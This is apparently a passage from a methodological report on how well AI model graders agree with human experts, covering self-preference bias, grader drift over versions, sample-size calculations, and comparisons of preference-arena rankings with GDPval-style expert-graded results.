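Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when they are random. Averaged over the five dimensions, tau between the model's ranking and the physicians' was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. If no systems tied, Gemini ordered 22 of the 30 pairs of systems as the physicians did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12. Random ordering would match the physicians on about 15.

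GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, but this doesn't fully explain its score. If it had only moved itself from last place to first, it would have matched the physicians' order on three of the six pairs in each dimension, for a tau of 0. Its score was below 0, so it must have misordered some of the other systems too. It also can't have put OpenEvidence first every time, because any grader that does so gets at least three pairs right.

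The ensemble of models had a tau of −0.067, lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone. Combining graders cancels out individual errors only if the errors are independent and no grader's preferences are much stronger than the others'. GPT-5.5's preference for itself was probably strong enough to lower the ensemble's tau.

These correlations are rough. On a single dimension, a random order of four systems has a one in six chance of reaching a tau of 0.667 or more, and the five dimensions are not independent tests, since a grader that favors a system will tend to favor it on all of them. Some mismatches also mean little. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini differed by only 0.6 points, so a grader that swapped the two would be penalized for a very small difference. The gap between Gemini's 0.467 and Claude's 0.267 amounts to three pairs, too few to justify picking one grader over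 the other. A useful baseline would be the tau between two random halves of the physicians, which anyone can compute because the ratings are public.

The graders also reported more extreme win differences than the physicians. This may be partly because they were prompted to use the full scale and to call a tie only when two answers were truly indistinguishable. Feng and colleagues describe no such instruction for the physicians, who called 45% of the accuracy comparisons between Gemini and Claude about equal. Random errors by physicians may also contribute, since they pull the physicians' average margins toward zero. A leaderboard built on these graders would show wider gaps between systems than physicians see.

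The physicians' ratings may be a weak standard. The physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, counting ratings within one step on the five-point scale as agreement. Random ratings would agree 52% of the time by the same measure. Weighted kappa was low, between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is enough time to read two answers but hardly enough to look up a doubtful dose.

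Length seems to have influenced the physicians as well. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Graders and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. A longer answer may be more complete, but if both groups also reward padding, this shared error raises their agreement and goes unnoticed.

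OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the authors have no affiliation with the company and analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the evaluation. Those with an OpenEvidence account favored its answers on accuracy more strongly (+33.8) than those without one (+22.6), so some may have recognized its style. These limitations matter more for the claim that OpenEvidence is the best tool than for the comparison with the graders, which mostly ranked it first too.

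In the same month, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models beat specialized clinical tools, including OpenEvidence. According to Feng and colleagues, 12 physicians from a single institution scored each answer in that study separately against a standard rubric. The questions came from an institution's ChatGPT service. A grader could match one of these panels closely and contradict the other, so it is risky to treat any one panel as the truth.

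### Where graders matched people closely

Grading is easiest when the grader has the answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recall both versions of facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses against a list of accepted answers. Three graduate annotators in computer science and AI graded responses from four frontier models by the same criteria, and their grades matched the grader's 90% to 93% of the time, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. The grader gave full credit about 1.4 percentage points more often than the annotators did, but it ranked the four models in the same order.

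Grading scientific formulas takes a little more judgment. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models propose equations to explain data from fields such as ecology and materials science. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, checks each equation against a list of scientific requirements, for example that a quantity never becomes negative, and rates on five levels how much of a hidden equation the model has recovered. It can test an equation by running it as code. GPT-4.1, an older model, decides whether an equation a model wrote from memory matches a published one.

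Five researchers with scientific training relabeled 135 items for each of these scores, without knowing which model had produced an item or what the grader had decided. Kappa between the grader and their majority verdict was 0.82 for the requirements, 0.84 for the hidden equations and 0.77 for the memory test, compared with 0.87, 0.84 and 0.76 between the researchers themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that the graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the comparison favors the graders, because it measures them against a majority and the researchers against one another. Even so, the grader's kappa on the scientific requirements was lower than the researchers', so it is probably somewhat worse at judging these than a typical researcher.

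The highest agreement figure comes from a computer security benchmark, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers staged break-ins on ten cloud servers and gave AI agents a copy of each compromised disk. The agents had to report what the intruder had done and plan the repair. Security experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a hidden scheduled job that restarts the intruder's software. Three graders (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) each gave up to three points per checkpoint for detecting the problem and up to two for the repair plan, and the benchmark averages their scores.

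One security expert then graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the graders' scores. Weighted kappa between the expert and the graders was 0.94, and their scores differed by at most one point for 98% of the checkpoints. Averaging the three graders' scores worked here, unlike in the clinical study, because the graders differed mainly in strictness. But with only one expert, we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more or less closely than the graders did.

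Agreement was more mixed in chemistry. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), agents ran simulated experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms drives a reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on several criteria. Two chemists graded 60 pieces of reasoning, six from each of ten models, without knowing the models or the scores. On whether an agent clearly predicted what each mechanism would produce, the rank correlation between the graders and the chemists was 0.86 for one chemist and 0.92 for the other, close to the 0.94 between the two chemists. On whether the proposed experiment would tell the mechanisms apart, it was 0.82 for one and 0.58 for the other, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.88. These correlations compare the average scores of ten models, so errors on individual pieces of reasoning can average out.

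The most open-ended task in this group is judging AI-written research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes unusual research ideas about language models. An automated pipeline turned the ideas into experiments and reports, and GPT-5.5 picked the better of two reports. To check its verdicts, the team recruited 50 people online with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

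GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, and the participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. The participants were so split that a grader that always sided with the majority would have scored only 72% to 78%, so 68% looks good. But the sample is tiny, and the confidence interval runs from 54%, barely better than chance, to 80%.

The paper also reports a less favorable result for GPT-5.5, on ideas before the pipeline developed them. Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees scored ideas from four methods. They put Gemini's last, with an average of 3.68, and Claude's joint first, with 4.03. When GPT-5.5 judged ideas in a tournament, Gemini's won 54.4% of their matches and Claude's won 48.9%. The two tests used different criteria, since the raters scored overall quality while GPT-5.5 looked for ideas that were coherent but unlikely to occur to researchers in the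 field. The raters also saw only ten ideas per method. Still, Artiles and colleagues calibrated GPT-5.5 against people on reports, and its results there give little reason to trust its judgments of ideas.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Field | Experts | Blinded | Sample | Grader–expert agreement | Expert–expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Clinical answers | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Yes | 620 questions, 1,156 comparisons | Tau over four systems: 0.467, 0.267 and −0.200 | 74–77% within one step; weighted kappa 0.09–0.38 |
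| Artiles and colleagues | AI research reports | 50 online participants with graduate degrees | Yes | 10 pairs, five verdicts each | 68% | 58% |
| Kuroki and colleagues | Chemistry experiments | 2 chemists | Yes | 60 pieces of reasoning from ten models | Rank correlation 0.86 and 0.92 (predictions), 0.82 and 0.58 (experiment design) | 0.94 (predictions) |
| Huang and colleagues | Scientific laws | 5 researchers with scientific training | Yes | 135 items per score | Kappa 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77 | Kappa 0.87, 0.84 and 0.76 |
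| Wang and colleagues | Security incidents | 1 security expert | To the graders' scores | 60 checkpoints, ten attempts each | Weighted kappa 0.94 | None (one expert) |
| Pan and colleagues | Factual recall | 3 graduate annotators | Not given | Answers from four models | 90–93%; kappa 0.82–0.88 | Not given |

The table can't show whether agreement is rising or falling, because each study uses different tasks, graders and measures. The clinical study would be worth repeating on later models, since its 1,156 comparisons, at two minutes each, take about 40 hours of physicians' time, far less than a GDPval evaluation. Recruiting the physicians is harder, and Feng and colleagues describe the cost of collecting new ratings as a barrier to keeping such benchmarks current.

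### Why the results differ so much

Grader capability does not explain the differences. GPT-5.5 did respectably on research reports but was the worst grader of clinical answers. GPT-5.4-mini, a much smaller model, came close to the experts on scientific laws.

The studies differ in how much judging they left to the grader. In the recall study, the list of accepted answers had already settled what counted as correct. In the security study, the researchers had staged the attacks, so they knew what the intruder had left behind. The grader of scientific laws had either the hidden equation or a checklist drawn from published papers. In each case, as with the rubrics in *MKA*, people had made the hard judgments before the grader started. The clinical graders had no such reference, so they had to know whether a treatment was right and then decide which of two acceptable answers would help a physician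 more.

The chemistry study is a cleaner test of this explanation because the graders, the chemists and the pieces of reasoning were the same for both criteria. To score a prediction, a reader mostly checks whether the text names a specific, observable result for each mechanism. To score an experiment, the reader has to work out whether it would distinguish between the mechanisms, and one chemist and the graders diverged on this criterion. With only ten models, the difference could still be due to chance.

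The chemistry study also tested whether a higher rubric score means better work. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine models to reason through the steps that the rubric rewards, the graders gave all nine higher average scores for their predictions, but none became detectably better at identifying the mechanism.

The graded work also varied more in quality in some studies than in others, and wider variation makes agreement easier. The security benchmark covers 23 models with average detection scores from 52% to 79%, and the chemistry study covers models ranging from a small open one to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clinical study compared three frontier models and a specialized tool, and the physicians could hardly tell two of the four apart on accuracy. A developer choosing between frontier outputs faces a situation closer to the clinical study's.

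The choice of experts also matters. Kuroki and colleagues first scored 30 pieces of reasoning themselves and compared the graders with those scores, and only later brought in independent chemists. Authors make a poor reference panel because they know what their rubric is meant to reward. Graduate students are adequate for checking an answer against a list because that task needs little expertise. Judging research may take more than a degree and a background in computer science, and agreement of 58% on a choice between two reports suggests that the participants found it hard to tell which was better.

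High agreement on recall, security and scientific laws is therefore weak evidence that graders can judge a legal memo. The clinical study is closest to that problem and has the worst results.

Model graders can also agree poorly with experts on human-written work. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, a Chinese newspaper article, describes a Cambridge-led project in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays. Only about half of the marks fell in the degree class that the examiners had awarded, though the researchers had tried giving the models the full marking criteria. The models marked the best essays down and the weakest ones up, and they rewarded length and elaborate vocabulary. The article doesn't report how often two examiners agree with each other, so it is hard to judge how poor this agreement is. But essay marking criteria leave the marker to decide whether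 an argument is rigorous, so they help much less than a list of facts to check.

### Do graders favor their own work?

GDPval's grader appeared to favor its own model family, a tendency researchers call self-preference. GPT-5.5's clinical verdicts are the clearest recent example. One proposed cause is that models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own writing highly predictable.

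Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, which tested 20 models for bias toward their own answers. More capable models were not less biased, and in some cases they were more biased. Tech Times concludes that stronger models often had a heavier bias, which slightly overstates a finding of mostly no correlation. The researchers built pairs of answers meant to be equal in quality, so that any consistent preference for a model's own answer would be bias. However, they matched the pairs without human labels, and if a model's own answer was in fact slightly better, preferring it was correct.

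If the finding holds, replacing an old grader with a newer one will not remove the bias. This is a problem for AI developers because a company's strongest grader is usually its own latest model, and the outputs the company most needs to grade come from the same model family.

Other studies found much less self-preference. Wang and colleagues compared each of their three graders with the average of all three, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own company's models. This check would miss a preference that all three graders share, but it would have caught self-preference like GPT-5.5's in the clinical study. The recall study found at most weak evidence of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol gave full credit more often than the human annotators did, by 2.0 points for its own answers and by 0.9 to 1.5 points for those of the other three models.

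The difference probably comes from the tasks again. A grader has little room to favor anyone when checking whether a report mentions a particular file, but a lot when judging which answer is more useful. Yang and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation, since having models score several dimensions separately reduced the bias by about 31.5%. Most of the bias remained, though, and the clinical graders were strongly affected even though they rated five dimensions.

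GPT-5.5 may have preferred its own clinical answers because they were usually shorter than the others, not because it recognized its own writing. A model trained to write concise answers may also reward them when it grades. The physicians appear to have wanted more detail. If so, their standards differed from GPT-5.5's, and it would have favored any system that wrote briefly. A team could test this by asking GPT-5.5 to grade pairs in which the other systems' answers had been cut to the length of its own. Either cause would have the same effect on the ranking, but hiding or rewriting the style of an answer would help against self-recognition, while a difference in standards calls for better instructions to the grader.

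Even a grader from a different company may be biased in this way. Tech Times describes a problem that researchers call preference leakage, in which developers train one model on text written by another, and the second model or one of its relatives later grades the first. The grader then rewards habits that the first model learned from the grader's own family. Outsiders can rarely rule this out because most companies do not disclose their training data.

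As a precaution, Kuroki and colleagues discarded every score that a model gave its own reasoning. But GPT-5.4 still graded GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.7 still graded Claude 4.5 Haiku. Excluding all scores within a model family would have left four of the ten models with a single grader each.

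## Telling a real decline in agreement from noise

The agreement studies each measured different graders on different work at a single time, so they can't show whether graders are getting closer to expert judgment or further from it. That requires repeating the same measurement, and even then the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a law firm's grader agrees with its lawyers on 66% of memos this year and 61% next year. The grader may be less able to judge the newer memos. But the firm may also have drawn an unlucky sample, switched to a newer version of the grader or replaced two of its lawyers. Or the memos may now be as good as a lawyer's, which lowers percent agreement even if the grader is as skilled as before.

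### Repeating the measurement

A series needs two sets of work. One is a fixed set of outputs from the first round, with the experts' verdicts on them. The other is a fresh set that each new generation of models produces on comparable tasks, with new expert verdicts. The team also keeps two graders, the current version and a frozen copy of the original. Both graders grade both sets in every round.

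The items in the old set and their human verdicts never change, so only a change in the grader can move its agreement with them (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*). Li tested this on human ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The new grader scored up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 old items, Li's monitor detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 old items, re-graded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. An old set of a few dozen items is therefore too small to reliably reveal a subtle change.

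Fresh items are necessary because a grader can keep doing well on old work and fail on new work. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader losing agreement with people because the cases have changed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of this with small graders trained to pick the correct one of two answers to competition math problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and every grader did worse on answers by newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would have scored the same on both sets, and a change in the mix of verdicts can't explain the drop. Retraining on the newer models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. The graders were small models and the standard was an answer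 key, so the test is weak evidence about how quickly a frontier grader would stop agreeing with lawyers.

The frozen copy of the grader shows how much of a change comes from the work being graded. The second-round gaps here are invented, and each is the number of points by which the grader's agreement with experts falls short of the experts' agreement with one another. The first-round gap was 5.

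| | Old items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | 5 | 12 |
| Current grader | 4 | 7 |

The frozen grader does much worse on the fresh items, so the new work is harder to grade. The current grader recovers most but not all of that loss. If the frozen grader had a gap of 5 on both sets and the current grader had a gap of 11 on both, the update would be the cause of the decline, and the team could go back to the old version.

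Freezing a grader is easiest with models whose weights anyone can download, since a company can alter or withdraw a model it serves over the internet. Even a frozen grader's scores can vary between runs. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had graders score the same research proposals twice. For most graders, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.68 to 0.82. A team should therefore run each grader several times and average the results.

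The panel should also overlap from round to round. If at least half of the experts return and the newcomers grade some of the old items, the team can compare old and new experts on the same work.

### Agreement falls as models catch up with people

Imagine a grader that always prefers the professional's work without reading anything. It earns full credit whenever the expert does the same and half credit for every tie, so under GDPval's formula, $1 - |H - A|$, its average agreement is

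$$1 - w - \frac{t}{2}$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work and $t$ is the share of ties. Against a weak model with 10% wins and 10% ties, this grader scores 85%. Against a model with 45% wins and 10% ties, it scores 50%. The grader was equally useless both times, but anyone watching the raw figure would see it lose 35 points.

Once models are better than professionals, the effect reverses. If a model wins 80% of comparisons and ties 10%, a grader that always prefers the model scores 85%. Raw agreement can therefore fall until models are about as good as professionals and then rise again, even if the grader's skill stays the same. The best model already wins or ties about 74% of its GDPval comparisons, so a rise in raw agreement on that benchmark would now be weak evidence of better grading.

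Real graders do read the work, but part of their agreement with experts comes from knowing which side usually wins. Experts' agreement with each other also comes partly from this knowledge, which is one reason Patwardhan and colleagues give for the higher agreement on weaker models' work.

The figure to track is the gap between expert–expert and grader–expert agreement, which was 5.1 points in GDPval. If grader–expert agreement later fell from 66% to 61% while expert–expert agreement fell from 71% to 66%, the gap would be unchanged, and the fall alone would be no reason to distrust the grader.

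### When the gap misleads

The gap can also shrink for bad reasons. Assume again that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that experts and grader make independent mistakes. If an expert is right with probability $p$ and the grader with probability $q$, then

$$\text{gap} = (2p - 1)(p - q)$$

For GDPval, experts are right about 82% of the time ($p$) and the grader about 74% ($q$), so the gap is 0.64 × 0.08, or about 5 points. If the work became so hard to judge that experts were right 65% of the time and the grader 57%, the grader would still be 8 points less accurate than the experts, but the gap would shrink to 2.4 points. If experts were right 60% of the time and the grader 50%, which is no better than chance, the gap would be only 2 points. A team that watched only the gap would think its grader was improving even as its accuracy fell to chance.

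Near parity, where chance agreement is about 50%, a better figure is the share of the experts' margin over chance that the grader achieves:

$$\frac{\text{grader–expert} - 0.5}{\text{expert–expert} - 0.5} = \frac{2q-1}{2p-1}$$

In the three cases above, this value is roughly 0.75, 0.47 and 0. It becomes very unstable when experts barely agree with one another. In the last case, experts agree only 52% of the time, so the sample can't be used to test any grader. The team needs clearer tasks, better experts or more time per verdict.

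The gap also disappears when people and grader are equally unreliable. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a grader labeled whether models gave in when users challenged their answers. The kappa between two annotators was only 0.395, and the grader's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most errors to cases near the border between labels, which is plausible. But these comparisons cover just 30 items, so each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.3 in either direction, and a grader much worse than the annotators could have produced the same result.

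### How many items a round needs

Even when nothing has changed, two rounds will give different figures. The usual formula for the number of items per round, which software such as *evalci* (2026) also uses, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the agreement rates before and after. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The table converts the result to expert time, using the 109 minutes GDPval's experts took when they first graded a task and the two minutes physicians took to compare clinical answers.

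| Fall in agreement | Items per round | Hours at 109 minutes each | Hours at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% to 61% | 1,450 | 2,630 | 48 |
| 66% to 56% | 370 | 670 | 12 |

These hours cover only one expert verdict per item. Measuring agreement between experts requires at least two, so detecting a five-point fall on GDPval-style work would take about 5,300 hours per round, more than two and a half years of full-time work. A smaller round of 100 outputs with three experts each could reliably detect only falls of at least 11 to 19 points, depending on how much new information the second and third verdicts add. For long professional tasks, a practical indicator will therefore detect a large drop but miss a decline of a few points a year until it has continued for several years.

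The formula also assumes that items are unrelated, which is rarely true. If the brief for a legal memo is ambiguous, a grader may misread every memo written from it. With $m$ items per task and a correlation of $r$ between them, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent items. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each task, are worth about 760 at a correlation of 0.2, and even at 0.05 they are worth slightly less than the 1,450 needed. A team should therefore spend its budget on more tasks before it pays for more outputs per task. To compute the margin of error, it should resample whole tasks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with groups of related questions. That paper also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported error is half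 the true one, the team needs four times as many items as it thinks.

Pairing, or having two versions of a grader judge the same outputs, saves expert time because differences in difficulty between outputs cancel out. If on 15% of items one version matches the expert and the other doesn't, about 470 items are enough to detect a five-point difference in their agreement with the expert, and the old set already has expert verdicts. Pairing helps less when comparing one generation of models with the next, because the outputs have to be new, but reusing private tasks still removes some noise.

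Experts can also use their time more efficiently by rating more of some types of work than others. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having the grader score everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings on the types of work where the grader predicts them poorly. The team then has to weight the results, or the extra ratings on those types will make overall agreement look worse than it is. For a team that uses grader scores to supplement human ones, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests that if the squared correlation between grader and human scores is below 0.2, the team should improve the grader or discard its scores and analyze the human ones alone.

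Checking often creates false alarms too. If nothing changes, a team that runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one alarm. In Li's simulations, a common method that repeats the test after every new item raised an alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot ratings. Li instead uses a method that works like a gambler's account, which starts with $1. With each re-graded item, the monitor bets that the grader has changed, and it raises an alarm if the account reaches $100. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the account has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however often anyone looks. Li ran ten such accounts on the chatbot ratings, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%, and got false alarms in 2 of 60 runs.

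### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is unreliable when almost every verdict is the same, which is increasingly common as models improve.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked AI models to write code that predicts risks, such as the risk that a child-welfare hotline receives another report about a child if nobody investigates the first one. Past records are misleading here because some of the children got help after an investigation. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, and one of the researchers graded samples by the same rubric. The two agreed well on responses from older models. When newer models arrived in September 2026, Zhang and Coston checked agreement again with the same grader and rubric. The new samples had 105 responses from five newer models, 45 responses that were unusual or hard to grade,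 and 21 from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which replaced an earlier model during the study.

The table compares the 105 responses with 90 child-welfare responses from older Claude models.

| What the grader decided | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code estimate the right quantity? | 90 of 90; kappa 1.00 | 104 of 105; kappa 0.95 |
| Does the explanation mention the problem with past records? | 82 of 90; kappa 0.81 | 95 of 105; kappa 0.53 |
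| Does the explanation match the code? | 86 of 90; kappa 0.84 | 102 of 105; kappa 0.00 |

On the last question, agreement rose from 96% to 97% while kappa fell from 0.84 to zero. The researcher found three of the 105 explanations inaccurate, but the grader called all 105 accurate. They agreed on 102, which is the agreement expected by chance when a grader gives the same verdict every time, so kappa is zero.

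Neither figure is enough to tell whether the grader got worse. The grader missed every fault despite the 97%, but there were only three to find. A grader that still catches half of all faults would miss three in a row one time in eight. At this rate, a team would have to check about 1,050 responses to collect 30 faulty explanations. Checking difficult cases, like Zhang and Coston's 45, is a better use of time. On the same question, the grader and the researcher agreed on 43 of those cases, with a kappa of 0.65, so the grader can still recognize some inaccurate explanations. But a sample of hard cases can't estimate overall agreement, so a team also needs a random sample.

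Other reliability measures have the same weakness. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a low reliability index of 0.60 on one dimension and attributes it to scores near the maximum, not to disagreement among graders. When verdicts are this lopsided, the most informative figure is the share of the experts' rare verdicts that the grader matched, reported with the counts. Zhang and Coston had only one person's labels, so they also could not compare the grader with a second human.

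### Changes in the grader, the panel and the experts

Replacing the grader can affect results more than years of progress in the work it grades. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of submitted research papers the grader accepted fell by 52 points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, each on the same papers. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. Other updates have little effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model and found accuracy differences of at most 2.2 points, none of them statistically reliable.

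A newer version of a grader can be stricter or more lenient than the one before. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on research proposals, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the team can rescale them. If the order of the outputs has changed, rescaling won't restore the old ranking, and the team has to regrade everything with one version or keep the old one. If the scores have bunched up at one value, the new version is unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grader calls to find out which of these has happened. The check only compares the versions with each other, so the team still needs expert verdicts to know which is closer to expert judgment.

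A change of panel can also look like a decline. Two chemists checked the graders for Kuroki and colleagues, and the rank correlation on experiment design was 0.82 with one and 0.58 with the other. If the first had done one round of a series and the second the next, agreement would have appeared to fall, even if the difference between them was only chance.

The hardest change to notice is experts growing used to AI work. A lawyer who reads model-written memos every day may come to see their structure as normal and stop noticing what they leave out. If the grader has the same preferences, agreement will rise. The evidence is indirect. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study at Anthropic by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about how to analyze data. Blinded reviewers get no recommendation from an agent,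 so the effect on them may be much smaller.

A team can test whether its returning experts' standard has shifted by mixing old items into each round without telling them. If they now prefer the model's work more often than they did on the same items a year earlier, their standard has moved. Li notes that the old verdicts are then no longer a clean reference for the grader until someone refreshes them. The team also has to decide which standard it wants, since the experts may have learned to recognize good work in an unfamiliar style or may have stopped seeing its faults. Experts in the same field who rarely use AI can help settle this by explaining their own verdicts on the items where the returning experts changed their minds.

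## Comparing preference-arena rankings with expert-graded occupational results

Comparing published rankings takes an afternoon because other organizations have already collected the judgments, while a series of agreement measurements on long professional tasks takes thousands of expert hours. If a preference arena and an expert-graded occupational evaluation such as GDPval rank the same models differently, either the public likes something that professionals don't, or it overlooks something they want.

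This gap is relevant to model graders because developers often train them on pairs of answers labeled with the one a person preferred, and adjust graders' instructions until their choices match such preferences. Votes from the public are much easier to get than verdicts from lawyers or nurses. Arena (formerly LMArena), the best-known site for collecting such votes, has published about 140,000 of them, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) draws on that set.

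A grader trained to predict preference votes learns to reward whatever wins them. Suppose most people who ask about withholding rent prefer a confident memo with neat headings to a plainer one that gets the notice period right. A grader trained on their votes will favor headings too. When its developers test it on more votes, they will see it predict them more accurately, even as its grades move further from those lawyers would give.

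The gap between arena rankings and expert-graded results is therefore a reason for caution about any grader trained on public preferences. The evidence is indirect, because a grader that applies a rubric written by lawyers may be unaffected.

### Three kinds of verdict

Arena's main text ranking is based on votes by anyone who visits the site. By April 2026 it had more than 3.5 million votes, according to the bank MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). That many votes makes the margins of error narrow, but the leading models' scores are very close. CodeSOTA's copy of the ranking, *AI Text Arena*, lists two settings of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1502 and 1501, each with a margin of ±6. A one-point lead means winning 50.1% of votes. A later Arena overview gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs about 1/190 as much, a score of 1475.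 By the Elo formula, GLM-5.3-Flash should win 46% of its votes against Claude Fable 5.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a stricter category, Arena Expert, which keeps only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. It also describes eight occupational rankings, including one for law and government and one for medicine. These filters select questions without screening voters, so a question about an odd lease clause may come from a property lawyer or a worried tenant, and each gets one vote.

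In OpenAI's first GDPval results, as summarized in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, professional graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as a human professional's on 47% to 48% of the public tasks. GPT-5 at high effort came second, and GPT-4o reached about 12%. The best model has since reached about 74%. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. A model that often ties looks better when ties count, so a team should choose one metric before comparing scores.

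The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, also relies on human judgment. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, and its score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

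Model graders supply the third kind, on GDPval's own tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has models do the 220 public tasks and has model graders pick the better of two submissions, which yields Elo ratings. These are some of the leading entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*:

| Rank | Model and effort setting | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, max | 1866 | ±26 |
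| 2 | Muse Wonder Full, max | 1857 | ±25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 1838 | ±23 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 1836 | ±22 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2, max | 1830 | ±27 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |
| 10 | Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 1753 | ±24 |

The name GDPval-AA can mislead readers because the tasks come from professionals, but models grade the results. Comparing Arena with GDPval-AA therefore means comparing the public's preferences with the judgments of model graders, which may have picked up the public's tastes in training. If the two rankings match, that is no evidence that experts would agree with either.

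### How GDPval-AA changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed both the grader and the scale several times within a year, so a GDPval-AA score means little without a date.

| Time | Grader | What fixes the scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, later Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original scale, with GPT-5 (medium) at 1000 | GPT-5.2: 1428 |
| June 2026 (v2) | Panel of three | Professionals' work at 1000 | Opus 4.8: 1638 |
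| Early September 2026 | Panel of three | Revised anchor | |
| Later in September 2026 (v2.1) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 | Opus 5.5: 1866 |

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a top score of 1428 in the January version. By April, GPT-5.5 led on the same scale with 1785, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

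Artificial Analysis draws one of the three graders for each comparison rather than having the panel vote, and sends every task with audio or video to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Drawing among graders reduces the effect of any one grader's bias, but not of a bias that all three share. Favoritism toward a grader's own family is probably not the main cause of the current standings, since Claude models hold nine of the top fifteen places, but OpenAI, which also has a model on the panel, holds none.

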